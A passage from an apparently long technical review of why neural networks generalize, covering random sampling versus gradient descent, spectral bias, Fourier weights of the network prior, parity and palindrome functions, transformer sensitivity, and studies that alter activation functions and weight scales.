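3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor c, initially e ≈ 2.718, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace c by its square root and continue. Stop when ln c is at most 2^−17, because further steps then barely change the estimates.

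The walk would spend almost all its time at common accuracies if it accepted every proposal. The changing estimates push it towards rare combinations of training and test accuracy, including those with no training errors. It visits all combinations equally often only if the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and a range of test accuracies about ten points wide around the most common one. They divided this range among four or six walkers that could exchange weight settings. The longest run still took 645 hours.

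Almost all the settings with no training errors had about the same test accuracy, so random sampling from them would almost certainly give that accuracy. Pakman and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of the same binary networks trained by SGD and by full gradient descent, which uses all training images in every step. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling reached 28.5, 66.6 and 75.0 percent for 30, 300 and 600 training images, while full gradient descent reached 58.7, 83.2 and 88.5 percent.

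The table shows how many percentage points random sampling was behind full gradient descent, with the gap to SGD in brackets.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 (27.4) | 16.6 (11.7) | 13.5 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 (16.7) | 8.3 (6.5) | 12.6 (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 (27.1) | 15.4 (14.9) | 11.9 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 (24.6) | 14.4 (7.3) | 9.1 (8.4) |
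| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 (17.5) | 11.3 (6.1) | 5.4 (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 (25.6) | 15.5 (14.9) | 11.5 (11.7) |

Random sampling was less accurate in every case, by at least 5.4 points. All the gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images, but from 300 to 600 images, the gap to full gradient descent grew for the deeper network on MNIST, and the gap to SGD grew in three of the six cases. Some of these changes may be noise, since the accuracy of the trained networks often varied by several points between runs.

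The gaps in accuracy also shrink partly because both methods approach 100 percent. But the ratio of errors grew for the base network on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the base network's ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so training's advantage does not clearly disappear with more data.

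The earlier experiments differed in how they selected networks as well as in how much data they used. Yang and colleagues selected parameter settings with a low training loss, whereas Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, required only correct training labels. Requiring a low loss can exclude networks that barely get the labels right, which may be why random sampling did better in Yang and colleagues' experiments. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Peleg and Hein found that SGD did better than random sampling even among networks with similar loss.

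More data should still help random sampling, because each additional example rules out some functions that generalize badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that parameters learned from a large training set also fit any smaller part of it, yet training on the smaller set usually finds a worse solution. The volume hypothesis can explain this if the worse solutions fill more of the volume when data are scarce. The results for the binary networks are consistent with this explanation, since the range of test accuracies among interpolators narrowed as the training set grew.

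### The shares of architecture and training

In the ten-class experiments, an unbiased learner would get 10 percent of the test images right, however many images it was trained on. Any higher accuracy from random sampling must come from the parameter-function map. With 30 training images, random sampling achieved 38 to 51 percent of full gradient descent's improvement over chance, depending on the network and dataset. With 600, it achieved 83 to 91 percent.

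By this measure, the architecture accounts for most of the useful preference once there are a few hundred training images, but training accounts for about half or more when there are only 30. This division is rough because architecture and training interact. For example, Peleg and Hein found that widening the networks didn't improve results under random sampling but made SGD more effective. Training also matters more if we count errors, since random sampling still made about twice as many as training did on MNIST with 600 images.

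For larger training sets, the best evidence is the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, in which sampling and SGD had almost the same error with 10,000 images. This suggests that the architecture's share continues to grow, but the comparison relies on the infinite-width approximation. The direct measurements use at most 600 images and only binary weights. A separate way to test whether the prior shapes the result is to change a network's prior and then train it.

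## Smooth functions versus short programs, 2018 to 2025

Much of trained networks' bias toward certain functions comes from the architecture, so it matters which functions have a high P(f). Neither the coding-theorem bound nor the counting experiments showed whether these are functions with short programs or smooth ones. Parity and a few similar functions distinguish the two possibilities because they have short programs but are not smooth. Random networks of the usual kinds provably almost never compute them.

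### How many bits must flip

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved a simplicity bias for very wide ReLU networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. They wrote the bits as +1 and −1, drew weights and biases from Gaussians, and counted how many bits of a string must flip before its class changes.

For large n, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If one flips randomly chosen bits one after another, the average number of flips before the class changes grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3. For strings of 1,000 bits, the nearest string in the other class is therefore at least about 5 flips away on average, while random flipping takes about 330 flips to change the class. For a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions, the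 corresponding averages are about 1 and 2.

A rough calculation explains the linear growth. The network computes a number whose sign determines the class. Call the typical size of this number s. In a ReLU network, flipping one input bit changes the number by a random amount with variance at most about 4s²/n. If successive changes were independent, it would take at least n/4 flips for their combined variance to reach s², which is roughly when the sign changes. The nearest string in the other class is much closer because there are so many strings at each distance.

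De Palma and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST. The distance to the nearest input with a different classification still grew with n at the predicted rate, and correctly classified images were farther from the boundary than misclassified ones.

They conclude that the probability of parity is exponentially small in n. The averages alone do not prove this, because the average distance can be 5 even if a minority of functions, such as parity, have a distance of 1. The Fourier expansion of the prior, which other researchers worked out the following year, makes a proof possible.

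De Palma and colleagues also state that every function with this kind of smoothness has low Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity is low only compared with the full table of 2^n outputs. A perceptron with 1,000 inputs never has a sensitivity above about 25, but it can compute so many different functions that most of them need a description of nearly a million bits.

### Which frequencies a network learns first

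In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, …, 50, sampled at 200 points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They called this preference for low frequencies spectral bias.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explained why very wide networks learn smooth functions before rough ones. They proved that the error can be split into separate directions in the space of functions, and that training reduces it at a different rate in each. Suppose each training step removes 10 percent of the remaining error in a smooth direction but only 0.1 percent in a rough one. Removing 99 percent of the error then takes 44 steps in the smooth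 direction and about 4,600 in the rough one.

Spectral bias therefore concerns the order and speed in which a network learns frequencies, rather than P(f), which is the subject of simplicity bias. A network can learn low frequencies first and still fit the high ones later, so the order affects generalization mainly if training stops early. When Rahaman and colleagues added a high-frequency wave to the target values for MNIST images, the error on clean validation data fell, then rose as the network began to fit the wave.

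One of their experiments comes closer to measuring P(f). After training, they moved the parameters a short distance in random directions, and the high frequencies in the network's output faded long before the low ones. They concluded that parameters which produce high frequencies need fine tuning and occupy a small volume. But the experiment sampled only parameters near trained solutions, so it doesn't give the total volume of parameters that produce a given function.

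The smoothest function that fits the data does not always generalize best. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in modern classifiers for CIFAR10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR10, however, changes that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class.

### The prior as a sum of parities

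Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, calculated how strongly the prior favours each Fourier degree. They used the Gaussian process approximation for very wide, fully connected networks whose n inputs are each +1 or −1. The number φ(x) that such a network computes before thresholding is a random sum of parities:

φ(x) = Σ_S √μ_|S| · ω_S · χ_S(x).

The sum runs over all 2^n sets S of input bits, χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, and the ω_S are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The weight μ_k depends only on the number k of bits in the product, so all parities of three bits, for example, have the same weight.

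For small k and large n, the weight μ_k of each parity of k bits shrinks roughly as 1/n^k, because there are about n^k/k! such parities and their total weight hardly changes with n. With 100 inputs, each parity of three bits therefore has a weight on the order of 10,000 times smaller than a single bit's.

Yang and Salman also proved a rule that holds for every activation function, the nonlinear function applied by each unit. The even-degree weights never increase with degree, so μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 and so on, and the same goes for the odd-degree weights μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5. This is enough to prove De Palma and colleagues' claim about parity:

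1. Suppose that the sign of φ(x) equals the parity of all n bits for every input. Multiplying φ(x) by this parity then gives |φ(x)|, so the coefficient of full parity in the sum is the average of |φ(x)| over all inputs.
2. Every other coefficient is the average of φ(x) multiplied by some other pattern of +1s and −1s. Its size cannot exceed the average of |φ(x)|, so full parity must have the largest coefficient of all.
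3. Half of all parities have an even degree and half an odd one. By Yang and Salman's rule, full parity's coefficient has the smallest variance, or ties for it, in its half, which contains 2^(n−1) coefficients. The chance that it is nevertheless the largest is at most 1 in 2^(n−1).
4. Parity and its negation are equally likely, so each has a probability of at most 2^−n.

For 100 bits the upper limit is about 10^−30. The true probability must be far lower, because the argument uses only the order of the weights and ignores how quickly they fall. The program for parity hardly grows with n, since only n itself takes more digits to write. For long enough inputs, parity is therefore much rarer among wide random networks than one would expect from its short program, whichever universal computer is used to define program length.

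### Networks with little or no simplicity bias

Yang and Salman's rule does not require the weights to fall, and in some networks they barely do. They repeated the seven-bit counting experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with 10,000 draws. With ReLU units, a single function made up more than 10 percent of the sample. With the error function (erf), an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, repeated functions became rarer as they increased the variance of the network's weights, and at a variance of 4 no function appeared twice.

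A sample of 10,000 contains only about 50 million pairs, so it could have missed a bias among rarer functions. The calculated weights are stronger evidence. In an erf network with 32 layers, a weight variance of 4 and no bias terms, all odd degrees have equal weight and all even degrees have none. The network is therefore equally likely to compute any function whose output reverses when all inputs reverse. There are 2^64 such functions of seven bits, including parity and the functions that copy one bit, so each has a probability of exactly 2^−64 in the wide limit.

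This is consistent with the result of De Palma and colleagues that distances grow with n at the same rate for every activation function. They note that with tanh the constant factor can shrink exponentially with depth, so a deep network may show almost no bias at realistic input sizes. The preference for smooth functions therefore depends on the architecture and weight scale. Some researchers have since chosen activation functions to shift the preferred frequency.

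Yang and Salman also compared how much weight the prior and training give to each degree. In most networks they examined, training all layers gave high degrees a larger share than the prior did. They checked this by training networks on polynomials of various degrees. Training all layers worked better than training only the last layer, except when the target was a constant. Training can therefore weaken the prior's preference for low degrees, but it does not remove that preference.

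### Palindromes

Parity is rare because its output changes whenever any input bit flips. Other functions with short programs are rare for a reason unrelated to smoothness. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights are usually drawn independently from the same distribution. Swapping two inputs has the same effect as swapping two columns of weights, and the swapped weights are as likely as the originals. Two functions that apply the same rule to the inputs in a different order must therefore have the same probability.

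Consider the function that outputs 1 if a 100-bit string is a palindrome. It compares the first bit with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, for 50 pairs in all. Reordering the inputs gives a function that compares the bits in some other set of 50 pairs. The first bit can have any of 99 partners, the next unpaired bit any of 97, and so on, so the number of different pairings is

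99!! = 99 × 97 × 95 × … × 1 ≈ 2^260.

These functions are all different and equally probable, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the palindrome function has a probability of at most about 2^−260, or 10^−78.

The palindrome function has a short program because it only has to compare the string with its reverse. In Python, `x == x[::-1]` does this in 12 characters, or 96 bits. For most other pairings, a program needs about 260 bits just to list the pairs. A prior based on short programs would therefore make the palindrome function enormously more probable than its scrambled versions, whereas a fully connected network gives them all the same probability. The difference grows with the length of the string. At 1,000 bits, the upper limit on the network's probability for the palindrome function is about 2^−4,262, while the program stays the same.

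The table applies the same count to other functions of 100 bits, all of which have short programs.

| Function | Sensitivity | Number of different reorderings | Resulting limit on P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first bit | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | about 8 | 1 | none |
| Parity of the first 50 bits | 50 | about 2^96 | about 2^−96 |
| Parity of all bits | 100 | 1 | none |
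| Palindrome | about 2 × 10^−13 | about 2^260 | about 2^−260 |

Reordering does not change full parity, so this argument places no limit on its probability, and the Fourier weights are needed to show that it is rare. The palindrome function, by contrast, has nearly the lowest average sensitivity possible, because only one string in 2^50 is a palindrome and the function is therefore almost constant. It also has a short program, but it is still rare. Neither low average sensitivity nor a short program is enough to make a function probable.

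### Symmetry during training

The same symmetry carries over to training. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, showed that applying the same reordering to the input coordinates of every training and test example leaves a fully connected network's predictions unchanged on average. This holds for SGD and common variants such as Adam. With SGD and Gaussian initial weights, it also holds for any rotation of the input space. A learner with such a symmetry needs as much data for a simple task as for the most complicated version of it that those reorderings or rotations can produce.

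In their first task, each example has d inputs, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that input, so adding up the inputs solves the task. But a learner that treats all rotations alike can only guess when the nonzero input is in a new position, because the example is then at right angles to every training example, whichever sign it has. After d/2 training examples, at least half of the positions are still new, so the expected error is at least 25 percent.

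In the main example from Li and colleagues, the inputs are Gaussian and the label depends on whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that does not depend on the input dimension d, while a fully connected one needs a number proportional to d². The d² arises because each rotated version of the task divides the input space into two perpendicular halves, and specifying the division takes about d²/4 numbers. Li and colleagues also labelled CIFAR10 images by whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second, and convolutional networks again needed much less data.

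Learning to recognize palindromes may take only a modest number of training examples. A label carries at most one bit, so a learner that can identify any of the 2^260 pairings needs at least 260 examples. That is far more than it would take to pick a 12-character program from a short list, but it is not many by the standards of machine learning. Random strings would be nearly useless as training data, since almost none are palindromes. A small P(f) proves that the network has no special preference for the palindrome function, but training might still find it.

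Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, used symmetry to determine which Boolean functions fully connected networks can learn efficiently. They studied gradient descent with noise added to each step, starting from weights distributed symmetrically around zero. Such a network can do noticeably better than a constant guess if and only if the function has a sizeable Fourier weight on a parity of very few bits or of nearly all bits. Parities of intermediate size are hard because a symmetric learner has to be able to find every one of them, and there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 bits out of 100.

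There is only one parity of all 100 bits, so symmetry doesn't make it hard to learn. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that a two-layer network can begin to learn it from suitable starting weights of 0, +1 or −1. But in several experiments, networks with Gaussian starting weights had failed to learn it. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) examines this contrast for parities of almost all bits. If every starting weight is +1 or −1, SGD on a two-layer ReLU network reaches perfect accuracy. With Gaussian starting weights and a particular loss function, limited-precision gradient descent provably fails.

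Initial weights of +1 and −1 help a network learn parity because each hidden unit then adds up n terms that are each +1 or −1. The possible sums are spaced two apart, and the parity of the input alternates from each sum to the next. The parity can therefore be read directly from the unit's sum, which is generally not true with Gaussian weights. This supports the idea that the starting distribution shapes what training finds. It also means that parity is hard for networks whose weights are drawn in common ways, rather than for neural networks in general.

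### An exchange about what networks cannot "see"

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote two of the papers on the prior, summarized the theory for AI safety researchers in a 2020 forum post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. One commenter argued that the relevant kind of simplicity was closer to smoothness than to Kolmogorov complexity. On that view, networks would be good at filling in values between known examples but not necessarily at other kinds of prediction.

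Skalse replied that Kolmogorov complexity was relevant too, but agreed that not every function with a short program fills a large volume of parameter space. Skalse said there were functions that a network "normally cannot 'see' properly", such as palindromes and the identity function, which copies a string of input bits to the same number of outputs. A fully connected network trained to copy only odd numbers, Skalse noted, will not reliably copy even ones.

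The reordering argument also applies here. There are 100! ways to connect 100 inputs one-to-one with 100 outputs, so the identity function has a probability of at most about 2^−525. The network fails on even numbers because the training data contain only odd numbers, which all end in 1 in binary, so it can fit them by always setting the last output to 1. As Skalse observed, the identity function is very smooth, so it is a difficulty for both sides of the exchange.

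Another reader objected to measuring complexity on tables of outputs, because a table leaves out which inputs are close to each other. For images and other continuous data, smoothness depends on that closeness. Skalse answered that most complexity measures roughly agree, so a bias that shows up under several of them should also exist under the ideal one. The measures disagree on parity and palindromes, even though both are natural examples of functions with short programs. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, another forum post about the theory, illustrates low Kolmogorov complexity with a function that checks whether an image has an even number of black pixels. This function is parity, which wide random networks almost never compute.

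### Sensitivity in transformers

Most of these results concern fully connected networks, but current language models are transformers. A transformer processes all positions of a sequence together. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory at each step.

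In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs, mostly on strings of 20 bits. They divided sensitivity by string length, so a uniformly chosen function scores about 0.5 and parity scores 1. When they drew weights from a wide range, between −10 and 10, random transformers were much more concentrated at low sensitivity than random LSTMs. With the much smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though transformers still scored somewhat lower.

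The difference persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained both architectures until they made no errors. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but it ended much lower in the transformers. The random labels did not favour a smooth function, so the preference must have come from the networks and their training.

Transformers do better on one kind of parity and recurrent networks on the other. The parity of only 4 of the 40 bits has a sensitivity of 4 and a score of 0.1. In these experiments, transformers learned such functions almost perfectly, even when 10 percent of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and generalized badly. Earlier studies had found that transformers have difficulty learning the parity of all bits. Recurrent networks learn it easily and can extend it to longer strings,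 since they only need to store one bit and flip it whenever they read a 1. The two functions have programs of similar length, so program length does not explain why transformers learn one so much more easily.

An early explanation for why transformers struggle to learn parity was that they cannot compute it for strings of every length. Later work showed that they can, using layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network. But training did not find these solutions. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained why by studying how easily a small change in the parameters destroys a function.

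They considered a transformer with outputs of +1 or −1 and moved its parameters a tiny distance in a random direction. For long enough inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about

sensitivity / n,

minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity, the sensitivity is n and the bound is 1, which is the change one would get by replacing every output with 0. For a function that copies the first bit the bound is 1/n, and for majority it is about 0.8/√n, so both approach zero as inputs get longer. In experiments, the loss around trained solutions became steeper with input length for parity but not for majority.

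A transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore sits at an isolated point in parameter space, where nearby parameters give much less sensitive functions. This would make parity unlikely to arise from random parameters and hard for gradient descent to reach. However, the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, so it does not rule out learning parity on strings of a fixed length. It also covers only the parameters around a single solution, not the total volume of all solutions.

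A preference for low sensitivity can also hinder learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies training data in which some input bits are wrong. LSTMs generally fail to learn Boolean functions from such data, while transformers learn some but not others. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their preference for low sensitivity.

### Low degree on unseen inputs

When the training data omit part of the input space, the preference for smooth functions leads to specific predictions there. Abbe and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied learners that choose the interpolator with the lowest degree profile. The degree profile ranks functions by their Fourier weight at the highest degree, breaking ties at the next highest, and so on. Hahn and Rofin cite the paper's experiments as evidence that transformers prefer low-degree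 functions.

Suppose the target is the parity of 20 bits, but the last ten bits are +1 in every training example. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so the parity of the first ten bits fits the training data equally well and has degree 10 instead of 20. A learner that prefers low degrees will learn it and be right on only half of all 20-bit strings. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that if some bits are always +1 in training, the interpolator with the lowest degree profile ignores them, so it must fail whenever the target depends on them.

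A learner that prefers short programs could well make the opposite choice, because "multiply all the bits" is a shorter instruction than "multiply the first ten bits". This difference between the two kinds of simplicity matters for generalization because the example resembles training on short problems and testing on longer ones. The network that copied only odd numbers made the same kind of mistake. It kept the last output constant, which has degree 0, instead of copying the last bit, which has degree 1.

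### Parity in small steps

Hahn and Rofin note that the steepness around parity disappears if the transformer has a scratchpad, where it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. The network can then go through the string one bit at a time, writing down the parity so far. Each new entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the string. For a 40-bit string, this replaces one function of sensitivity 40 with 40 steps of sensitivity about 2, and transformers learn functions of so few bits well.

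This changes which functions the whole procedure can easily compute, but not the network's preference, since every step is still a function of low sensitivity. The steps have to be reliable, because a single mistake reverses all later entries. If each step is correct 99.9 percent of the time, the final answer for 40 bits is right about 96 percent of the time.

The proofs that parity is rare or fragile apply to networks that must answer in one pass. When a network can take repeated steps, a short program of simple instructions can be easy to run even if the function it computes is as sensitive as possible, and some architectures can run any program this way.

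## Changing the bias by changing the network, 2024 and 2025

If the prior over functions shapes what a network learns, changing the prior should change the result of training. Most earlier studies measured the bias of ReLU networks, where it is hard to change, so some other property of those networks could have explained their good generalization, as Mingard and colleagues point out. Studies from 2024 and 2025 changed the bias by using other activation functions or larger weights, then trained the altered networks.

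### The complexity of an untrained network

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) compared many kinds of untrained network. Most of these had two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one output. They drew the parameters at random and computed the output on a grid of 64 × 64 points to get a grayscale picture of the function. They then measured the picture's complexity in three ways.

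The main measure splits the picture into waves and takes their average frequency, giving stronger waves more weight:

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|,

where |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave with frequency k. Another measure does the same with polynomials and their order. Both are measures of smoothness. The last is a Lempel-Ziv score for the sequence of outputs. All three rose and fell together across the networks, so this comparison cannot separate smoothness from short programs any better than the counting experiments could.

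Random ReLU networks almost always computed smooth functions, even with six layers or weights ten times the usual size. This is largely because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, without changing the output's pattern. With tanh, larger weights turn a gentle S-shaped curve into a sharp step, and further layers combine these steps into more complex patterns. The table lists the effects of several changes.

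| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| tanh, Gaussian or sine units instead of ReLU | higher, especially with large weights |
| More layers | higher for most activation functions, but not for ReLU |
| Multiplying the outputs of units together | higher, even with ReLU |
| Layer normalization | removes the effect of weight size |
| Adding each layer's input to its output | close to the lowest level at any depth |
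| More units per layer | none |

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture has its own preferred level of complexity, which happens to be low for the most popular ones, and that networks therefore have no general simplicity bias. As an extreme case, they built a network that adds up sine waves of all frequencies with equally distributed strengths. With random parameters, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but Teney and colleagues found it practically useless. The network also failed when they used it to repeat the "guess and check" experiment of Chiang and colleagues. This failure supports the view that guessing works because of the architecture.

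These measurements describe a typical random network, whereas simplicity bias concerns the probability of individual functions. Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, most random networks can still compute complex functions, because there are so many more complex functions.

### The same networks after training

Teney and colleagues used a task based on remainders to test whether the preferred complexity matters after training. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M, where M is 10, 7 or 4. The smaller M is, the more often the label changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only for M = 10.

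For the other activation functions, the researchers multiplied each unit's sum by a constant before applying the function. This has the same effect on the prior as larger weights but doesn't change the weights. With a well-chosen constant, some of these networks generalized in all three versions. For Gaussian units, the best constant increased as M became smaller, so a prior with higher frequencies worked better on the harder versions.

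A preference for smooth functions explains why ReLU networks fail on two of the three versions. A preference for short programs does not, because the programs for the three versions differ only in the number M.

In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the target value. Networks whose random functions were very smooth relied on the colour, the easier feature. Networks with a larger constant made more use of the digit, but past an intermediate value, accuracy on the digit fell.

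Earlier work had suggested that a complex function at the start of training causes a complex function at the end. Teney and colleagues tested this by starting gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simple ones. The trained network did not compute a complex function, which suggests that the architecture causes both the initial and the final complexity.

The supplement to *Neural Redshift* states that one architecture generalizes better than another if its preferred complexity is closer to the target's. This general claim is stronger than the evidence, since some activation functions failed on the remainder task with every constant tried. The claim is also hard to use for predictions, because it rests only on the assumption that a network's complexity after training rises with its complexity before training, by an unknown amount.

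Teney and colleagues also tested transformers. They gave untrained copies of GPT-2 a random token and had each generate 100 more. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and more so with ReLU than with tanh or sine units. This experiment measures the complexity of generated text, which is only loosely related to P(f).

### Ordered and chaotic networks

Mingard and colleagues returned to the seven-bit functions, where researchers can study the prior one function at a time. Their main network had ten layers of 40 tanh units. They drew its weights from a Gaussian distribution and varied the spread, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Yang and Salman had already found that the bias in such networks weakens as the weights grow.

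The reason is a transition between two regimes, which differ in how each layer changes the representations of similar inputs. In the ordered regime, where the weights are small, each layer makes the representations more alike, and after enough layers the network treats all inputs almost the same. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, each layer amplifies small differences, so the representations drift apart.

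The extreme case is easy to calculate. If the weights are so large that tanh units only output values near 1 or −1, a wide layer without bias terms changes a correlation of ρ into

(2/π) arcsin ρ.

The correlation between two inputs falls from 0.9 to 0.71 after one layer, 0.34 after three and about 0.015 after ten. After ten layers, the network gives them the same label only slightly more than half of the time. ReLU layers instead bring inputs closer together. The preprint of the 2025 article shows that in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight spread, every function has the same probability.

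At σ_w = 1, the tanh network's prior is nearly identical to a ReLU network's. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with different values of σ_w on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function.

On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than the one with σ_w = 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on the most complex ones. The function that the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the functions that the σ_w = 8 network learned were usually more complex.

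There are two reasons for caution. The simple targets came from shuffling strings that began with a chosen number of ones, which Mingard and colleagues acknowledge strongly favours unbalanced functions. A preference for unbalanced outputs would therefore help on these targets, even if the network did not prefer simple functions in any other sense. Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, and Peleg and Hein found that large starting weights can make SGD generalize worse for reasons unrelated to the prior.

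### How strong the bias must be

The network with σ_w = 8 still has a very strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. To explain why it nevertheless generalizes badly, they compare the bias with the number of functions at each level of complexity.

There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. Suppose the probability of a function falls with its complexity as

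P(f) ∝ 2^(−αK).

The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If α is smaller, the number of functions grows faster than the probability of each one falls, so the total probability increases exponentially with complexity.

The next table applies this to an idealized set with exactly 2^K functions at each whole-number level K from 0 to 127, for a total of 2^128 − 1 functions.

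| α | Simplest function compared with a most complex one | Share of draws with K below 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^38 times as probable | 50% |
| 0.9 | about 10^34 times as probable | 1.2% |
| 0.65 | about 10^25 times as probable | 0.00002% |
| 0 | equally probable | about 5 × 10^−18 % |

With α = 0.65, the simplest function has roughly the advantage that Mingard and colleagues estimated for σ_w = 8, but fewer than one draw in a million comes from the simpler half of the scale. Each simple function is more probable than each complex one, but there are so many complex functions that the network almost always produces one of them. A vast number of complex functions also fit the training data, and most of these are wrong on the remaining inputs.

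The measurements agree with this. The total probability was spread almost evenly over the Lempel-Ziv scores with σ_w = 1, but rose steeply towards the highest scores with σ_w = 8. Mingard and colleagues conclude that good generalization needs a bias that approximately cancels the growth in the number of functions with complexity.

The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation. The average probability of a seven-bit function is about 3 × 10^−39, so a function 10^25 times as probable would appear about three times in 10^14 draws. Mingard and colleagues extended the measured total probabilities to lower complexities and divided each total by an estimate of the number of functions at that complexity. For five-bit functions, the chaotic network's sample did include the simplest functions, and the total probability rose with complexity, as the extrapolation assumes.

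A network needs little structure to produce a factor this large. If its outputs for the 128 inputs were jointly Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.05 between any two, it would give two inputs the same label 52 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Yet each constant function would have a probability of about 10^−13, some 5 × 10^25 times the average.

An even spread over complexity levels also does not show that networks favour short programs. The procedure described earlier, which picks the number of ones uniformly and then any function with that many ones, has no preference beyond class balance. About a quarter of the functions it draws can be specified in 64 bits or fewer by listing the positions of the ones. That share is below the 50 percent for exact cancellation but far above the share for α = 0.9, so class balance alone could account for much of the cancellation. Mingard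 and colleagues also plotted the total probability against entropy and against the length of a Boolean expression. The curves differed in detail, but the chaotic network was closer to uniform sampling under every measure.

### Removing the complex functions

If the chaotic network fails because it has access to too many complex functions, removing them should help. Mingard and colleagues tested this by setting a maximum complexity and discarding every learned function above it. They used 100 training inputs, which left 28 unseen inputs and 2^28 (about 268 million) functions that fit the data, few enough to list. They could therefore also calculate the error of an unbiased learner with the same limit.

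When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further made the unbiased learner steadily worse, in line with a standard bound for a learner that fits m examples with one of about 2^K functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most about

(K ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / m,

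which grows linearly with the limit K. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit made little difference, because it hardly ever learned complex functions anyway. In 10,000 samples, it never produced a function with a Lempel-Ziv score much above 70, while the network with σ_w = 8 never produced one much below 70.

The unbiased learner shows that the chaotic network's problem is not specific to neural networks. An unbiased learner can generalize well if someone removes the complex functions in advance, but this requires knowing how complex the target is. The network with σ_w = 1 doesn't need that knowledge.

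The preprint repeats the experiment with functions that have short descriptions but are rare in the prior. With five-bit inputs and 16 training examples, the network with σ_w = 1 did worse than random guessing on parity. It also did not generalize very well on the string 1001 repeated eight times, which had never appeared among 10^8 random networks. An unbiased learner with a limit on Lempel-Ziv complexity does not have this difficulty with the repeated string. These results are what one would expect if the network's bias favours smooth functions. With seven-bit inputs and 100 of the 128 outputs known, however, the network generalized well on both functions, so enough data can overcome an unfavourable prior.

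### Predicting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues checked that the prior was responsible for these differences by using it to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, so by Bayes' rule its average posterior probability is roughly proportional to P(f)(1 − ε)^m.

There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so they grouped functions by complexity and used

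P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors. The second factor depends only on the target and the amount of data. It peaks near the target's complexity, and more sharply as m increases. All the information about the network is in P(K), which they had measured before any training.

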